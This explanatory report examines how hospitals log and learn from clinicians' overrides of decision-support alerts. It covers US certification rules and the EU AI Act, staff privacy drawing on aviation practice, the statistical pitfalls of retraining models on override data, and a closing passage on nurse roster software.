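Some recommendations never reach a screen, because a hospital may hide low-priority alerts or a score may stay just below the threshold. If the log leaves these out, nobody will notice that a filter is hiding useful warnings. Penda could tell that its clinicians were at first largely ignoring red alerts because it had also logged alerts for a comparison group without displaying them. A score that updates every 15 minutes for 500 inpatients would produce 48,000 values a day. The hospital could store every score but copy the full inputs into the log only for alerts and a random sample of the rest.

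### Clicks and actions

The response field records what the user did at the screen, which may not match the treatment the patient got. In the Seoul emergency department, physicians placed the same order again in 85% of sampled cases logged as not overridden. This mismatch may be less common for drugs whose alerts physicians override less often.

An override may also have no effect on the patient. In the study of six intensive-care units, patients never received the drug in about a third of overrides. The prescriber may have reconsidered, or a pharmacist may have intervened. If the log recorded nothing after the override, all of these patients would be counted as exposed to a risky drug.

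Doctors can also turn down an alert and later do what it advised. They accepted the kidney-disease alert at most 26% of the times it appeared, yet about half of the patients whose doctors saw it got an order in line with its advice. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of alerts and the second is a share of patients. Some of the orders had nothing to do with the alert, since about a third of patients under usual care got such an order too. The final-action field can show that the patient got the recommended treatment, but not that the alert was the reason.

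How long to wait before recording the final action is partly a matter of judgement. The Philadelphia trial of the nearly hard stop checked whether clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes, while the Seoul researchers checked for 48 hours. A short window misses a doctor who reorders the drug later that day, but a long one may include a new order placed because the patient's condition had changed. The log could store the time and dose of every related order so that analysts can choose the window. The dose matters because a doctor who reorders the drug at half the dose may be following the alert.

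An order doesn't show what the patient received, so the log also needs data from bedside scanning and infusion pumps, and a way to record that something was not given. This matters in a case like Hart's, where the most important action was a nurse not starting a drip.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the closest thing to a legal minimum comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the rules for certifying electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The criterion for decision support, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), replaced an older one on 1 January 2025, according to the office, then known as ASTP/ONC (2025).

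According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software must let "a limited set of identified users" export feedback data in a computer-readable format. The data must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback the user gave, the user, the date and the location.

Unlike the example entry, the list leaves out the patient, the version, the inputs, the default, the final treatment and the outcome. A hospital could export everything on the list and still not know whether anyone received the fluids. The rule also covers what the software must be able to do, so it doesn't require the hospital to study the data.

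The requirement for exportable feedback doesn't cover every kind of software. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) applies it to "evidence-based" interventions, and ONC's *decision support* puts models that derive relationships from training data in a separate "predictive" group. A fixed-rule blood pressure reminder would need exportable feedback, but a machine-learning sepsis score apparently would not. The criterion also mentions drug-interaction and allergy checks separately from evidence-based interventions, so the requirement may not cover the alerts that staff override most often.

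Hospitals have some say in what the software records. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) says clinicians can work with the developer to decide which actions are appropriate. A hospital could therefore ask for the software to record "modified" and "deferred" as well as "accepted" and "overridden".

Software can meet the requirement and still collect little feedback. Ontada's *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, a guide to a record system for cancer clinics, tells users to click a question mark at the top of the screen, choose a feedback form from a menu, then complete and submit it. Few clinicians are likely to do that between patients. A comment box inside the alert, like the one in the kidney-disease study, takes much less effort.

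ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule in October 2026, loosening the certification requirements. Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that developers of predictive tools will no longer have to disclose 31 "source attributes", such as who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. They will also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care and that the compliance burden discouraged investment.

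HTI-5 therefore revises the decision-support criterion, but it probably keeps the feedback export. Nonalgorithmic mentions no change to the export, and neither does Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, a certification company's account of the earlier proposal. That proposal would also have dropped the criteria for audit logs, which record who opened or changed a patient's record. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the final rule keeps every privacy and security requirement. An audit log can help show who had a chart open when an alert appeared, but it isn't designed to store the alert's advice.

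Nonalgorithmic argues that hospitals must now do the monitoring themselves and should record overridden alerts, reversed outputs and how long each review took. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. If reviewers left the AI's approvals alone, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not approved. These figures are public only because someone kept both the AI's answers and the final decisions, and because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

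### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. It lists minimum fields for remote biometric identification, but not for hospital systems. A developer could probably comply without logging the override reason or the final treatment, especially if those are stored in a different system.

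Hospitals must also keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Dennstädt and colleagues list this among hospitals' duties under Article 26(6). Developers have the same six-month minimum for logs they control. These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system.

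Six months is short for a hospital, because patients often bring negligence claims years after treatment. Dennstädt and colleagues point out that hospitals will also have to explain the AI's role in a decision when an affected patient asks. A hospital that has deleted the log entry could only guess what the software recommended and what the nurse saw. However, EU data protection law doesn't let hospitals keep personal data for longer than they need it, so a hospital that wants to keep the log for ten years must be able to explain why it needs to.

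### What different readers want from the log

A software developer who reads the example entry would notice that the record didn't list kidney disease, but wouldn't need to know who N-318 is. A manager might want to know who N-318 is and how often that nurse overrides sepsis alerts compared with other nurses. If the patient had died, the family's lawyer might ask why the nurse took only 95 seconds to reject a warning that turned out to be right.

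If N-318 expected the manager or the lawyer to read the comment, the developer might never hear about the catheter.

Vendors don't necessarily protect staff from this. CPSI's *DSI Dashboard and Feedback Report* (2024), a guide to another record system, explains that dashboard users can click next to a commenter to read that person's comment. Exporting without a filter gives them all the data. How well staff are protected then depends largely on whom the hospital allows to open the dashboard.

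### The override-data clause

The Right to Override Act, a US Senate bill that would also protect staff from punishment for overrides, is meant to limit who can see override data. The bill defines this as "any data related to adherence to or deviation from" the output of an AI decision-support system, including metadata and audit data. Because the definition covers adherence, a record that a doctor accepted every recommendation would have the same protection as a record of overrides.

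The bill would require an employer's policy to prohibit sharing override data about a specific professional, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. The employer could share a monthly total for a hospital with 900 nurses, but not a total for a night shift with two. The bill wouldn't stop the employer from recording names, so it is narrower than MeriTalk's description of it as requiring anonymity for clinicians who override an AI system.

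The bill has two exceptions. An employer may share the data when telling a patient or the patient's representative about a decision in that patient's care, and in a civil, criminal or administrative case about malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law.

These exceptions don't cover some ordinary uses. Under a literal reading of the bill, a nurse who tells the next shift "Adam held the fluids because she's on dialysis" is sharing override data about a specific professional with someone other than the patient. The bill is surely not meant to ban handovers, but it would need another exception to make that clear. It is also unclear whether "sharing" includes showing the data to a manager in the same hospital. If it does, the kind of individual coaching that reduced unresolved alerts at Penda could be illegal.

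Under the exception for legal cases, a lawyer suing a doctor could see the doctor's overrides, while a colleague who wants to help the doctor improve might not be allowed to. Clinicians deciding what to type in a comment box may well worry more about the lawyer.

### How airlines handle flight data

Airlines have faced the same conflict over recordings of their pilots. A modern airliner records hundreds of measurements throughout each flight, including its speed, height and the position of its controls. In flight-data monitoring, software searches these recordings for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. Since 2005, international standards have called for flight-data monitoring programmes for airliners weighing more than 27 tonnes. The standards require the programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. The United States has kept its version voluntary.

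Analysts typically study an event without seeing the crew's names. If they need to know why it happened, they ask a gatekeeper, who is often a pilot chosen with the pilots' union. The gatekeeper looks up the crew, contacts them and passes on their explanation without identifying them. This can reveal causes that the recording doesn't contain, such as a controller's request that the crew keep their speed up.

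The airline and its pilots know the limits of this protection beforehand. Since 2001, the US aviation regulator has had a rule against using data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. European guidance calls for a written agreement between the airline and its pilots on who may see the data, how long the airline keeps it, and when confidentiality may be lifted, for example because of gross negligence or a continuing safety concern.

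A hospital could appoint a gatekeeper too, such as an experienced nurse whom other nurses trust. But removing names protects hospital staff less than it protects pilots. Medical records usually show who gave each drug and when, so anyone with access to the patient's chart could often work out who N-318 is.

### Whether protection makes people report more

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where air traffic controllers could be punished until 2001 for mistakes they reported. A new law then made reports confidential and protected people who reported promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence. Naviair, the country's air traffic service, said it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

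This comparison exaggerates the change, because the 15 earlier reports were all about aircraft that had come too close to each other, which controllers already had to report. Reports of that kind still rose to between 40 and 50, about three times as many, and it seems unlikely that Danish airspace suddenly became three times as dangerous. But Naviair also promoted the new system to its controllers, so the legal protection may not explain the whole increase.

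Who receives the reports may also matter. In 1975 the US aviation regulator set up a scheme that protected people who reported safety problems. The regulator had NASA collect the reports from 1976, because it expected pilots to be more open with an agency that couldn't take away their licences. NASA removes the names before anyone else uses the reports.

Unlike these schemes, an override log has entries that the software creates automatically, whether or not staff feel safe. Protection can't increase the number of entries, but it could make the comments more honest. It might also make staff less likely to work outside the system or to accept recommendations they think are wrong. No published trial seems to have compared override comments with and without such protection, so hospitals have to rely on the evidence from aviation for now.

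### The case for keeping names

A hospital can detect some dangers only if it can link log entries to individual staff members. A nurse who steals opioids may use overrides to get them from the drug cabinet, and hospitals look for this by comparing each person's withdrawals with those of colleagues. A doctor who regularly dismisses kidney alerts without checking the patient's test results may need training, but a hospital that sees only ward averages could miss the problem for years.

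Names in the log can also protect staff. A nurse who claims that a manager cut her shifts after an override needs proof that the override happened and that the manager knew about it. The Right to Override Act would require employers to keep compliance records for the Labor Department, and they probably could not do that without identifying anyone.

A doctor's count of inappropriate overrides can mislead. Suppose a hospital has 200 equally careful doctors, and reviewers judge 10% of overrides inappropriate. If the reviewers check 20 overrides from each doctor, about nine doctors will have five or more inappropriate ones just by chance, and a manager who disciplined those doctors would be punishing them for bad luck. Real doctors do differ in how careful they are, so a high count is still a good reason to look at more of that doctor's cases.

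### Separate stores and a route back to the name

A hospital can keep names and still limit who sees them. The simplest way is to replace names in the main log with codes and give a gatekeeper the key, so that different people see different parts.

| Who | What they see | Staff names |
|---|---|---|
| Team treating the patient | The recommendation, the reason and the treatment, in the patient's record | Yes |
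| The clinician who responded | Their own entries and what reviewers thought of them | Their own |
| Software developers and reviewers | Full entries, with codes for staff and patients | No |
| Ward managers | Totals for groups of at least ten staff | No |
| Gatekeeper | The key that links codes to names | Yes, for a listed purpose |
| Patients and courts | Whatever the law entitles them to | Often |

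Coded entries are not anonymous, because if only two nurses were on the ward at 3 a.m., the time on an entry almost identifies who made it. Developers mostly need the intervals between events, such as the 95 seconds before the nurse declined, so the hospital could remove the date and exact times from their copy. The minimum group of ten is a judgement, and a small ward may have to combine several months or share a report with another ward to reach it.

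The hospital should also decide in advance when the gatekeeper may identify someone. If reviewers think an override was dangerous, the gatekeeper could first contact the clinician privately and give the reviewers the explanation without naming the clinician, as airlines do. If the explanation is poor and the same thing keeps happening, a panel that includes a staff representative could decide to name the clinician to their supervisor, after telling the clinician. If theft or deliberate harm is suspected, the gatekeeper should be able to go straight to investigators. The system should record every use of the key so staff can check whether managers are looking people up out of curiosity.

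None of this keeps the log out of court. A 2005 US law protects analyses that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, but it doesn't protect the original medical record, and courts have disagreed about documents in between. A reviewer's opinion that N-318 was right to decline the fluids might stay confidential, but the log entry itself probably would not. The hospital should explain this to staff before asking them to write comments.

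## Learning from overrides

An override log helps patients only if someone acts on it. The simplest way to use one is to find and repair faulty alerts, which needs no machine learning. A reviewer ranks the alerts by how often they appear and how often staff override them, reads the comments on the worst ones to find the fault, and then fixes or retires each alert. Retraining a statistical model on the log is riskier, because the log can't record what would have happened if staff had decided differently.

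### Finding and repairing faulty alerts

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 rule-based alerts that interrupted Mayo Clinic staff between January and June 2023. They left out drug-interaction and allergy warnings, and counted an alert as overridden if the user neither accepted nor acknowledged it. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time and the others about 75%.

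The researchers showed the worst alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff, who could immediately explain many of the overrides. The most overridden alert warned doctors that nobody had verified the patient's home medications. Pharmacists and doctors share that job, and the alert interrupted doctors who started before the pharmacist had finished. A suicide-risk alert for nurses relied on diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list, when it should have used the reason for admission.

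Staff overrode the medication alert 299,523 times out of 303,166 (99%) in six months. The alert may still have been useful, because some of the 3,643 responses to it may have caught a missing heart drug. Before retiring an alert, a hospital should check a sample of the cases in which someone acted on it. Some alerts can't be retired because they exist to meet regulations, as did four of the eight alerts with steadily high overrides.

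One alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, puzzled the panel because its overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The explanation came from interviews with clinical staff and managers. Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. The alert had originally given infection-control administrators a list of patients to check, but someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. At the hospital with most of the overrides, many nurses were new and felt that this surveillance wasn't their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to the administrators alone. They don't report what happened to the overrides afterwards.

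Comments can point to a fault more directly. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied rule-based alerts at Partners HealthCare in Boston. Of the 282 rules that had fired between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten typed comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as improvable, so the comments revealed faults in more than a quarter of the 282 rules. A rule counted as broken if it had fired against its own logic even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time.

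One broken rule warned that a patient taking the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Users complained that the patients did have a recent test. The rule fired by mistake when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning that the blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. After the repair, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. One doctor responded to another rule's alert with "you are stupid". That rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database filed carvedilol under a different class.

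Comments like this were useful for deciding which rules to check first. Picking 20 of the 120 rules at random would yield 12 or 13 faulty ones on average. Ranking the rules by how often they drew comments put only 8 faulty ones in the top 20. Ranking them by the share of comments that contained words or punctuation suggesting annoyance found 16. A simple statistical classifier found 17, but someone had to label a sample of comments to train it. Partners decided that staff could read every comment, since the average one was only 25 characters long. A daily email now lists them all and highlights those that suggest annoyance.

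These results probably overstate slightly how well the word list works, because the reviewer had used the same comments to decide where to look for faults. The method also can't find a rule that fails to fire when it should, since nobody comments on an alert they never see. Partners therefore also watches for changes in how often each rule fires.

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme in which Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked its clinicians to repair the hospital's alerts. It ran for two rounds in 2020. The hospital's 419 rule-based alerts were firing 488,425 times a week, and 42,982 of those firings interrupted staff. The team grouped related alerts and ranked each group by its total firings plus ten times the number of interruptions that staff had overridden. Each volunteer then picked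 an alert, reviewed its logic, its comments and the medical evidence, and discussed possible changes with the clinicians affected.

Twenty-four volunteers reviewed 84 alerts, modifying 42, turning off 10 and leaving 32 alone. McCoy and colleagues found that this removed 71,227 firings a week, about 15%, after adjusting for changes in how often the untouched alerts fired. A single unnecessary alert about chronic care management, which a primary care doctor had chosen to review, accounted for 40,813 of these. Changes to the other 51 alerts removed about 30,000.

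The volunteers competed for points, gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy, and one prize went to whoever removed the most clicks. That prize rewarded turning off a useful alert as much as a useless one. The review steps gave some protection against this, but McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts fired and didn't report whether patients did better or worse.

### Why an override isn't a correct answer

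To retrain a statistical model, a developer needs examples with correct answers. An override is only someone's judgement and doesn't prove that the recommendation was wrong. In the outpatient review of medication alerts, for example, prescribers overrode most kidney alerts, and reviewers judged most of those overrides inappropriate. A model trained to avoid overrides would learn to suppress these alerts.

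The staff's decisions have already changed patients' outcomes, so the outcomes are a less reliable guide than they seem. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff override 20 of the flags, and 2 of those patients deteriorate. They treat the other 80, which halves the number who deteriorate from 28 to 14.

| | Patients | Would deteriorate if untreated | Actually deteriorated |
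|---|---|---|---|
| Flag overridden, no treatment | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Flag accepted, treated | 80 | 28 | 14 |
| All flagged patients | 100 | 30 | 16 |

The log shows only 16 events because the alert prompted treatment that prevented others. A model retrained on the log will therefore estimate the risk for such patients at 16%, although their risk without treatment is 30%. If the hospital raises an alert only above 20%, the new version will stop flagging them. If staff then treat none of them, 30 will deteriorate instead of 16.

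Leaving out the treated patients makes the estimate worse. Only 2 of the 20 untreated patients deteriorated, which suggests a risk of 10%. Staff were good at identifying patients who didn't need treatment, so the untreated patients don't represent the rest.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If a hospital's treatment did nothing and 14 of its 80 treated patients were going to deteriorate anyway, its log would be identical, and 16% would be the right answer for that hospital. Without further assumptions, the log shows only that between 2 and 82 of the 100 patients would have deteriorated untreated. If the treatment never causes deterioration, the range narrows to between 16 and 82.

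This is the problem of selective labels. The log records the outcome of the action staff took, but not what would have happened under the one they rejected. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term more narrowly, for outcomes that nobody observes at all. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if a judge releases them. Hospitals have similar gaps, because a test result exists only if a doctor orders the test. In the example above, every patient has an outcome, but treatment has altered some of them, which *Ground(less) Truth* calls an intervention effect. A developer has to deal with both problems, and filling in missing test results won't correct for the effects of treatment.

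### How errors can grow with each update

In the example, the model's predictions are partly self-defeating, because a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a model estimates that comatose patients of a certain kind have a 5% chance of recovering, when 20% would recover on life support. If doctors trust the model and withdraw life support from all these patients, none recovers. Checking the model's accuracy after deployment would not reveal the harm, because the model would appear slightly too optimistic, and retraining would make it even more pessimistic.

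A third kind of feedback comes from the patient's record. Suppose a sepsis model wrongly flags 100 patients in a month, and clinicians accept the flag and record sepsis for 40 of them. A new version trained on those records will treat the 40 mistakes as correct answers and become more confident that similar patients have sepsis. If clinicians accept 50 false flags the next month because the model is more confident, the error grows. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two papers by Adam, Chang and colleagues, one from 2020 about feedback loops that degrade healthcare models and one from 2022 about errors that grow when developers update a model already in use.

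Wrong advice sometimes ends up in patients' records. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians in 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes. A developer who used those notes as examples of good care would train the next model to repeat these mistakes. The panel judged that 99% of the model's management advice agreed with local guidelines, so checking the notes against guidelines might not have caught many of the 67.

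Retraining can go wrong even when predictions have no effect on outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a developer who keeps retraining a model only on the cases it accepted, such as loan applicants who got a loan. It proves that the resulting model can be arbitrarily far from a stable solution, meaning a model that would still be the best choice once people had reacted to it. A hospital has a similar problem if doctors order a sepsis test only for patients the model flags. The model gets no test results for the patients it missed, so it can't learn to recognise them.

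Clinicians' trust in a model can also make its decline harder to detect. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a statistical risk model whose accuracy decayed. In one version clinicians ignored its predictions, in another they treated patients in proportion to the predicted risk, and in a third they treated nearly everyone above 50% risk and almost nobody below. When the decay mainly affected high-risk patients, it took much longer to detect if clinicians trusted the model more, because fewer of the affected patients remained in the monitored group. In another scenario, trust made little difference.

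### Correcting for the choices staff made

The first remedy is to record the treatment each patient received. The developer can then estimate the risk without treatment separately from the risk with it. This requires two assumptions. Among patients who look the same in the data, the choice to treat must be unrelated to how they would have fared. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated, a condition called overlap. Under these assumptions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to get a single answer from selectively observed outcomes. Without them, its method gives only partial answers.

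One way to use the treatment data is to weight untreated patients by the inverse of the probability of an override. If staff override a fifth of the flags for patients who look alike, each untreated patient counts five times, standing in for four similar patients who got treatment. In the example, the 2 events among 20 untreated patients become 10 among 100, so the weighted estimate is 10%, still far from 30%. Weighting fails here because staff acted on information that only they had. Perhaps they knew the 20 patients had just come back from physiotherapy, which explained their fast pulse.

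If the log had recorded the physiotherapy, the developer could have separated these patients from the others. But if staff override every flag for patients back from physiotherapy and treat everyone else, the other 80 include no untreated patients to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the data contain everything relevant. One reason is that the more consistently staff make the same decision for similar patients, the less information the log contains about what would have happened under the alternative.

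De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use this agreement as a source of information. They first train a model to predict experts' decisions. For each high-confidence prediction, they work out which experts' past decisions it depends on. If it depends on many experts, they infer that experts agree and use the predicted decision as the correct answer. If it depends on only one or two, or if the model's confidence is low, they use the observed outcome. They can therefore infer agreement even though only one person handled each case.

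Researchers tested the method on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The hotline's model predicted whether a child would enter foster care, so it missed children who were at risk but whom a social worker could help at home. Hotline workers consistently treated some of these cases as high risk, and the new method identified them much more precisely.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may share a mistake or a prejudice. If doctors throughout a hospital dismiss kidney alerts, for example, the method could treat a shared bad habit as expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how the method treats different demographic groups, which may reveal some biases but can't show that the experts are right.

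### Getting a second opinion on a sample

A hospital can also ask experts to review a random sample of recommendations, including ones that staff accepted. Suppose staff override 200 of 1,000 recommendations and accept 800. Reviewers check 50 of each and find that staff were right to override 30 of the first 50 and should have overridden 5 of the second 50. Scaled up, staff caught an estimated 120 wrong recommendations and followed 80, so 20% of all recommendations were wrong. Without scaling, the estimate would be 35%, because overrides make up half of the sample but only a fifth of all recommendations.

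The reviewers' answers can also serve as training examples, provided the reviewers are right. At first, they shouldn't know what staff decided. But if the chart doesn't mention the physiotherapy, they may wrongly agree with the model. They could judge the recommendation from the chart first, then read the override comment and judge it again. Cases where the comment changed a reviewer's mind should be especially useful to developers, since they show what information the model needs.

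### Testing whether staff know something the model doesn't

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether doctors use information the algorithm lacks, without asking them what they know. The test pairs patients who are identical in the data the algorithm uses, then randomly selects some pairs and swaps the doctors' decisions about the two patients. If the doctors know nothing extra, the swapped decisions should match the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If swapping usually makes the match worse, the doctors must be using something that isn't in the data.

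They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds points for eight items such as blood pressure and blood count. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been more accurate overall (60% against 55%) and missed only slightly more patients who needed admission.

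Yet the doctors used information that was missing from the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical score inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions made them match the outcomes less well in 42 pairs and better in 2. In the rest it made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The score leaves out blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about. An algorithm that is more accurate than the staff can therefore still be improved with their knowledge.

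The test shows only that the nine inputs omit some information. A newer model that uses the whole record might already capture it. Alur and colleagues also point out that they don't account for decisions that change the outcome. This matters more for a sepsis alert that leads straight to antibiotics than for bleeding, where a different specialist usually decides whether an admitted patient needs urgent treatment.

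If the test finds private information, the next step is to find where it helps. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group cases that look the same to an algorithm and use human judgement only in groups where it improves the prediction. In a chest X-ray task, the groups where it helped contained nearly 30% of patients.

However, a better prediction doesn't always lead to a better decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing what the person knows. Consulting them has no value if nothing they could say would change the best action. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, staff could tell apart 20 patients with a 10% risk and 80 with a 35% risk. If treatment is worthwhile above a 20%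 risk, this knowledge spares 20 people an unnecessary treatment. If treatment is worthwhile above a 5% risk, all 100 should get it, and the knowledge doesn't change the decision.

Shah and colleagues tested this with an image-recognition model and five radiologists who read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When a missed condition and a false alarm were equally bad, sending a radiologist the fifth of the images where review was most likely to improve the decision produced about 16 more correct decisions per 100 images. Sending the fifth where the radiologist would add the most information produced about 9 more. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed condition, a radiologist's opinion almost never changed the best decision, even on the images where radiologist and model disagreed most. The study scored each radiologist's answers against the majority view of the other four,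 so an error all five shared would have counted as correct.

A hospital with little time to review overrides could apply the same idea by starting with recommendations close to the treatment threshold, where a comment such as "just back from physiotherapy" could change what the patient should get.

### Letting chance decide

Random assignment solves the problem most directly, because the assignment doesn't depend on private information. It is acceptable only where clinicians would accept either option, such as extra monitoring now or another check in an hour. It would also need ethical approval and often the patient's consent. If the untreated risk is 30% and treatment halves it, a trial needs about 120 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

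The trial's results apply only to the kind of patient who took part. In the example, no ethics board would approve randomly withholding treatment from the 80 patients whom staff thought were in danger, so the trial wouldn't measure their risk without treatment. A hospital can instead randomise whether staff see a new alert, while the software silently records it for every patient. That would measure whether the alert helps patients, which may matter more to the hospital than the exact risk.

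### Why a falling override rate is a poor target

Once a hospital logs overrides, the override rate is the easiest figure to put on a dashboard. It falls when the advice improves, but also when staff stop checking the advice, when a manager criticises people who override, or when the software makes overriding harder.

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fall in the override rate can mean little. It reports that a new scoring method cut the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. Qwen 2.5, a large language model, produced the diagnoses from the records of 6,689 heart and circulation cases at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

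No clinician overrode any of these diagnoses. A formula did, by giving each diagnosis a score and rejecting it if the score fell below a threshold. The score combined the model's own rating of its confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the patient's record, and the length of its answer. When the model also rated its explanation as highly transparent, the formula was

score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length,

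and the threshold was 0.55. Suppose the confidence score is 0.9, the answer is an ideal length (which scores 1), and the similarity is only 0.1, the lowest the method allows. The total is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68, so the formula accepts a diagnosis that barely resembles the doctor's.

The override rate fell as Yu and colleagues adjusted the weights and thresholds. About 3,600 diagnoses went from rejected to accepted, but they don't report how many of these were correct. The formula rejected 99.3% of the model's least confident diagnoses and 1.7% of its most confident ones, mostly because it gives confidence so much weight, so this isn't evidence that clinicians would or should trust a confident model. The method also needs the recorded diagnosis, which a doctor seeing a new patient doesn't have yet. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their formula with physicians' real decisions, but so far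 the study gives no reason to think that anyone's decisions improved.

### Telling better advice from greater deference

To interpret a change in the override rate, a hospital needs to know how many recommendations were wrong and how often staff overrode the wrong ones and the right ones. In the sample review described above, 200 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and staff overrode 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Suppose the override rate then falls from 20% to 15%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

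| | Before | Better advice | Greater deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of wrong ones overridden | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Share of right ones overridden | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Override rate | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong and followed | 80 | 40 | 110 |
| Right but overridden | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Errors left | 160 | 130 | 170 |

On a dashboard that showed only the override rate, better advice and greater deference would look equally successful. But errors fall by 30 with better advice and rise by 10 with greater deference, and with greater deference more of the errors are wrong recommendations that reached the patient. If those errors do more harm than needless overrides, the difference between the two cases is even larger.

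A hospital can separate the two effects most clearly when it updates the software. It could run the new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks and have reviewers compare the two sets of recommendations without knowing which version produced which. Staff haven't seen the new advice yet, so any improvement must come from the software. After the switch, a second review would show whether staff still catch the mistakes that remain.

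Hospitals should keep a separate count of harmful recommendations that reach the final notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports 67 of these, compared with 118 visits in which the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version. If the first number rises while the second stays the same, clinicians are probably becoming less careful, or the advice is getting worse.

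These measures take a lot of reviewing when the software is rarely wrong. In the later Penda trial, 4.2% of red alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 2,400 red alerts to find 100 bad ones. Testing staff on old cases with known errors would take less work, although people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do on the ward.

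## Staff rosters, patient assignments and operating lists

Schedules are easier to check than medical recommendations, which need an expert to judge whether another treatment would have been better. A hospital can count how many nights each nurse worked and how late an operating list finished, usually within weeks. It can also score much of a draft roster that a manager rejected, because the draft shows how many nights each nurse would have worked. The draft doesn't show who would have called in sick, but selective labels are still a much smaller problem for schedules than for treatments.

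A ward can also revise a draft roster for days before publishing it, whereas staff may have only minutes to respond to a sepsis alert.

The main difficulty is that changing one person's schedule moves work to someone else. If a manager takes a nurse off the Saturday night shift, another nurse has to work it or the ward is short-staffed. An override can therefore help the nurse who asked for it and harm a colleague who didn't know about the request.

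### How software builds a roster

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, describe a system for 156 nurses in eight departments of a Taiwanese teaching hospital. A statistical model first estimates how much work each nurse can take on, using 18 inputs such as recent overtime. An optimisation program then builds the roster. It considers only rosters that meet every hard constraint:

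- every shift has its minimum number of nurses;
- nobody works more than one shift a day;
- nobody works more than five days in any six;
- nobody works a day shift straight after a night shift;
- every shift has enough nurses with the required skills.

The fourth rule is meant to guarantee 11 hours' rest, but as published it lets a nurse work a day shift right after an evening shift, which in a three-shift system usually leaves about eight hours. A manager who noticed this would have a good reason to change the draft.

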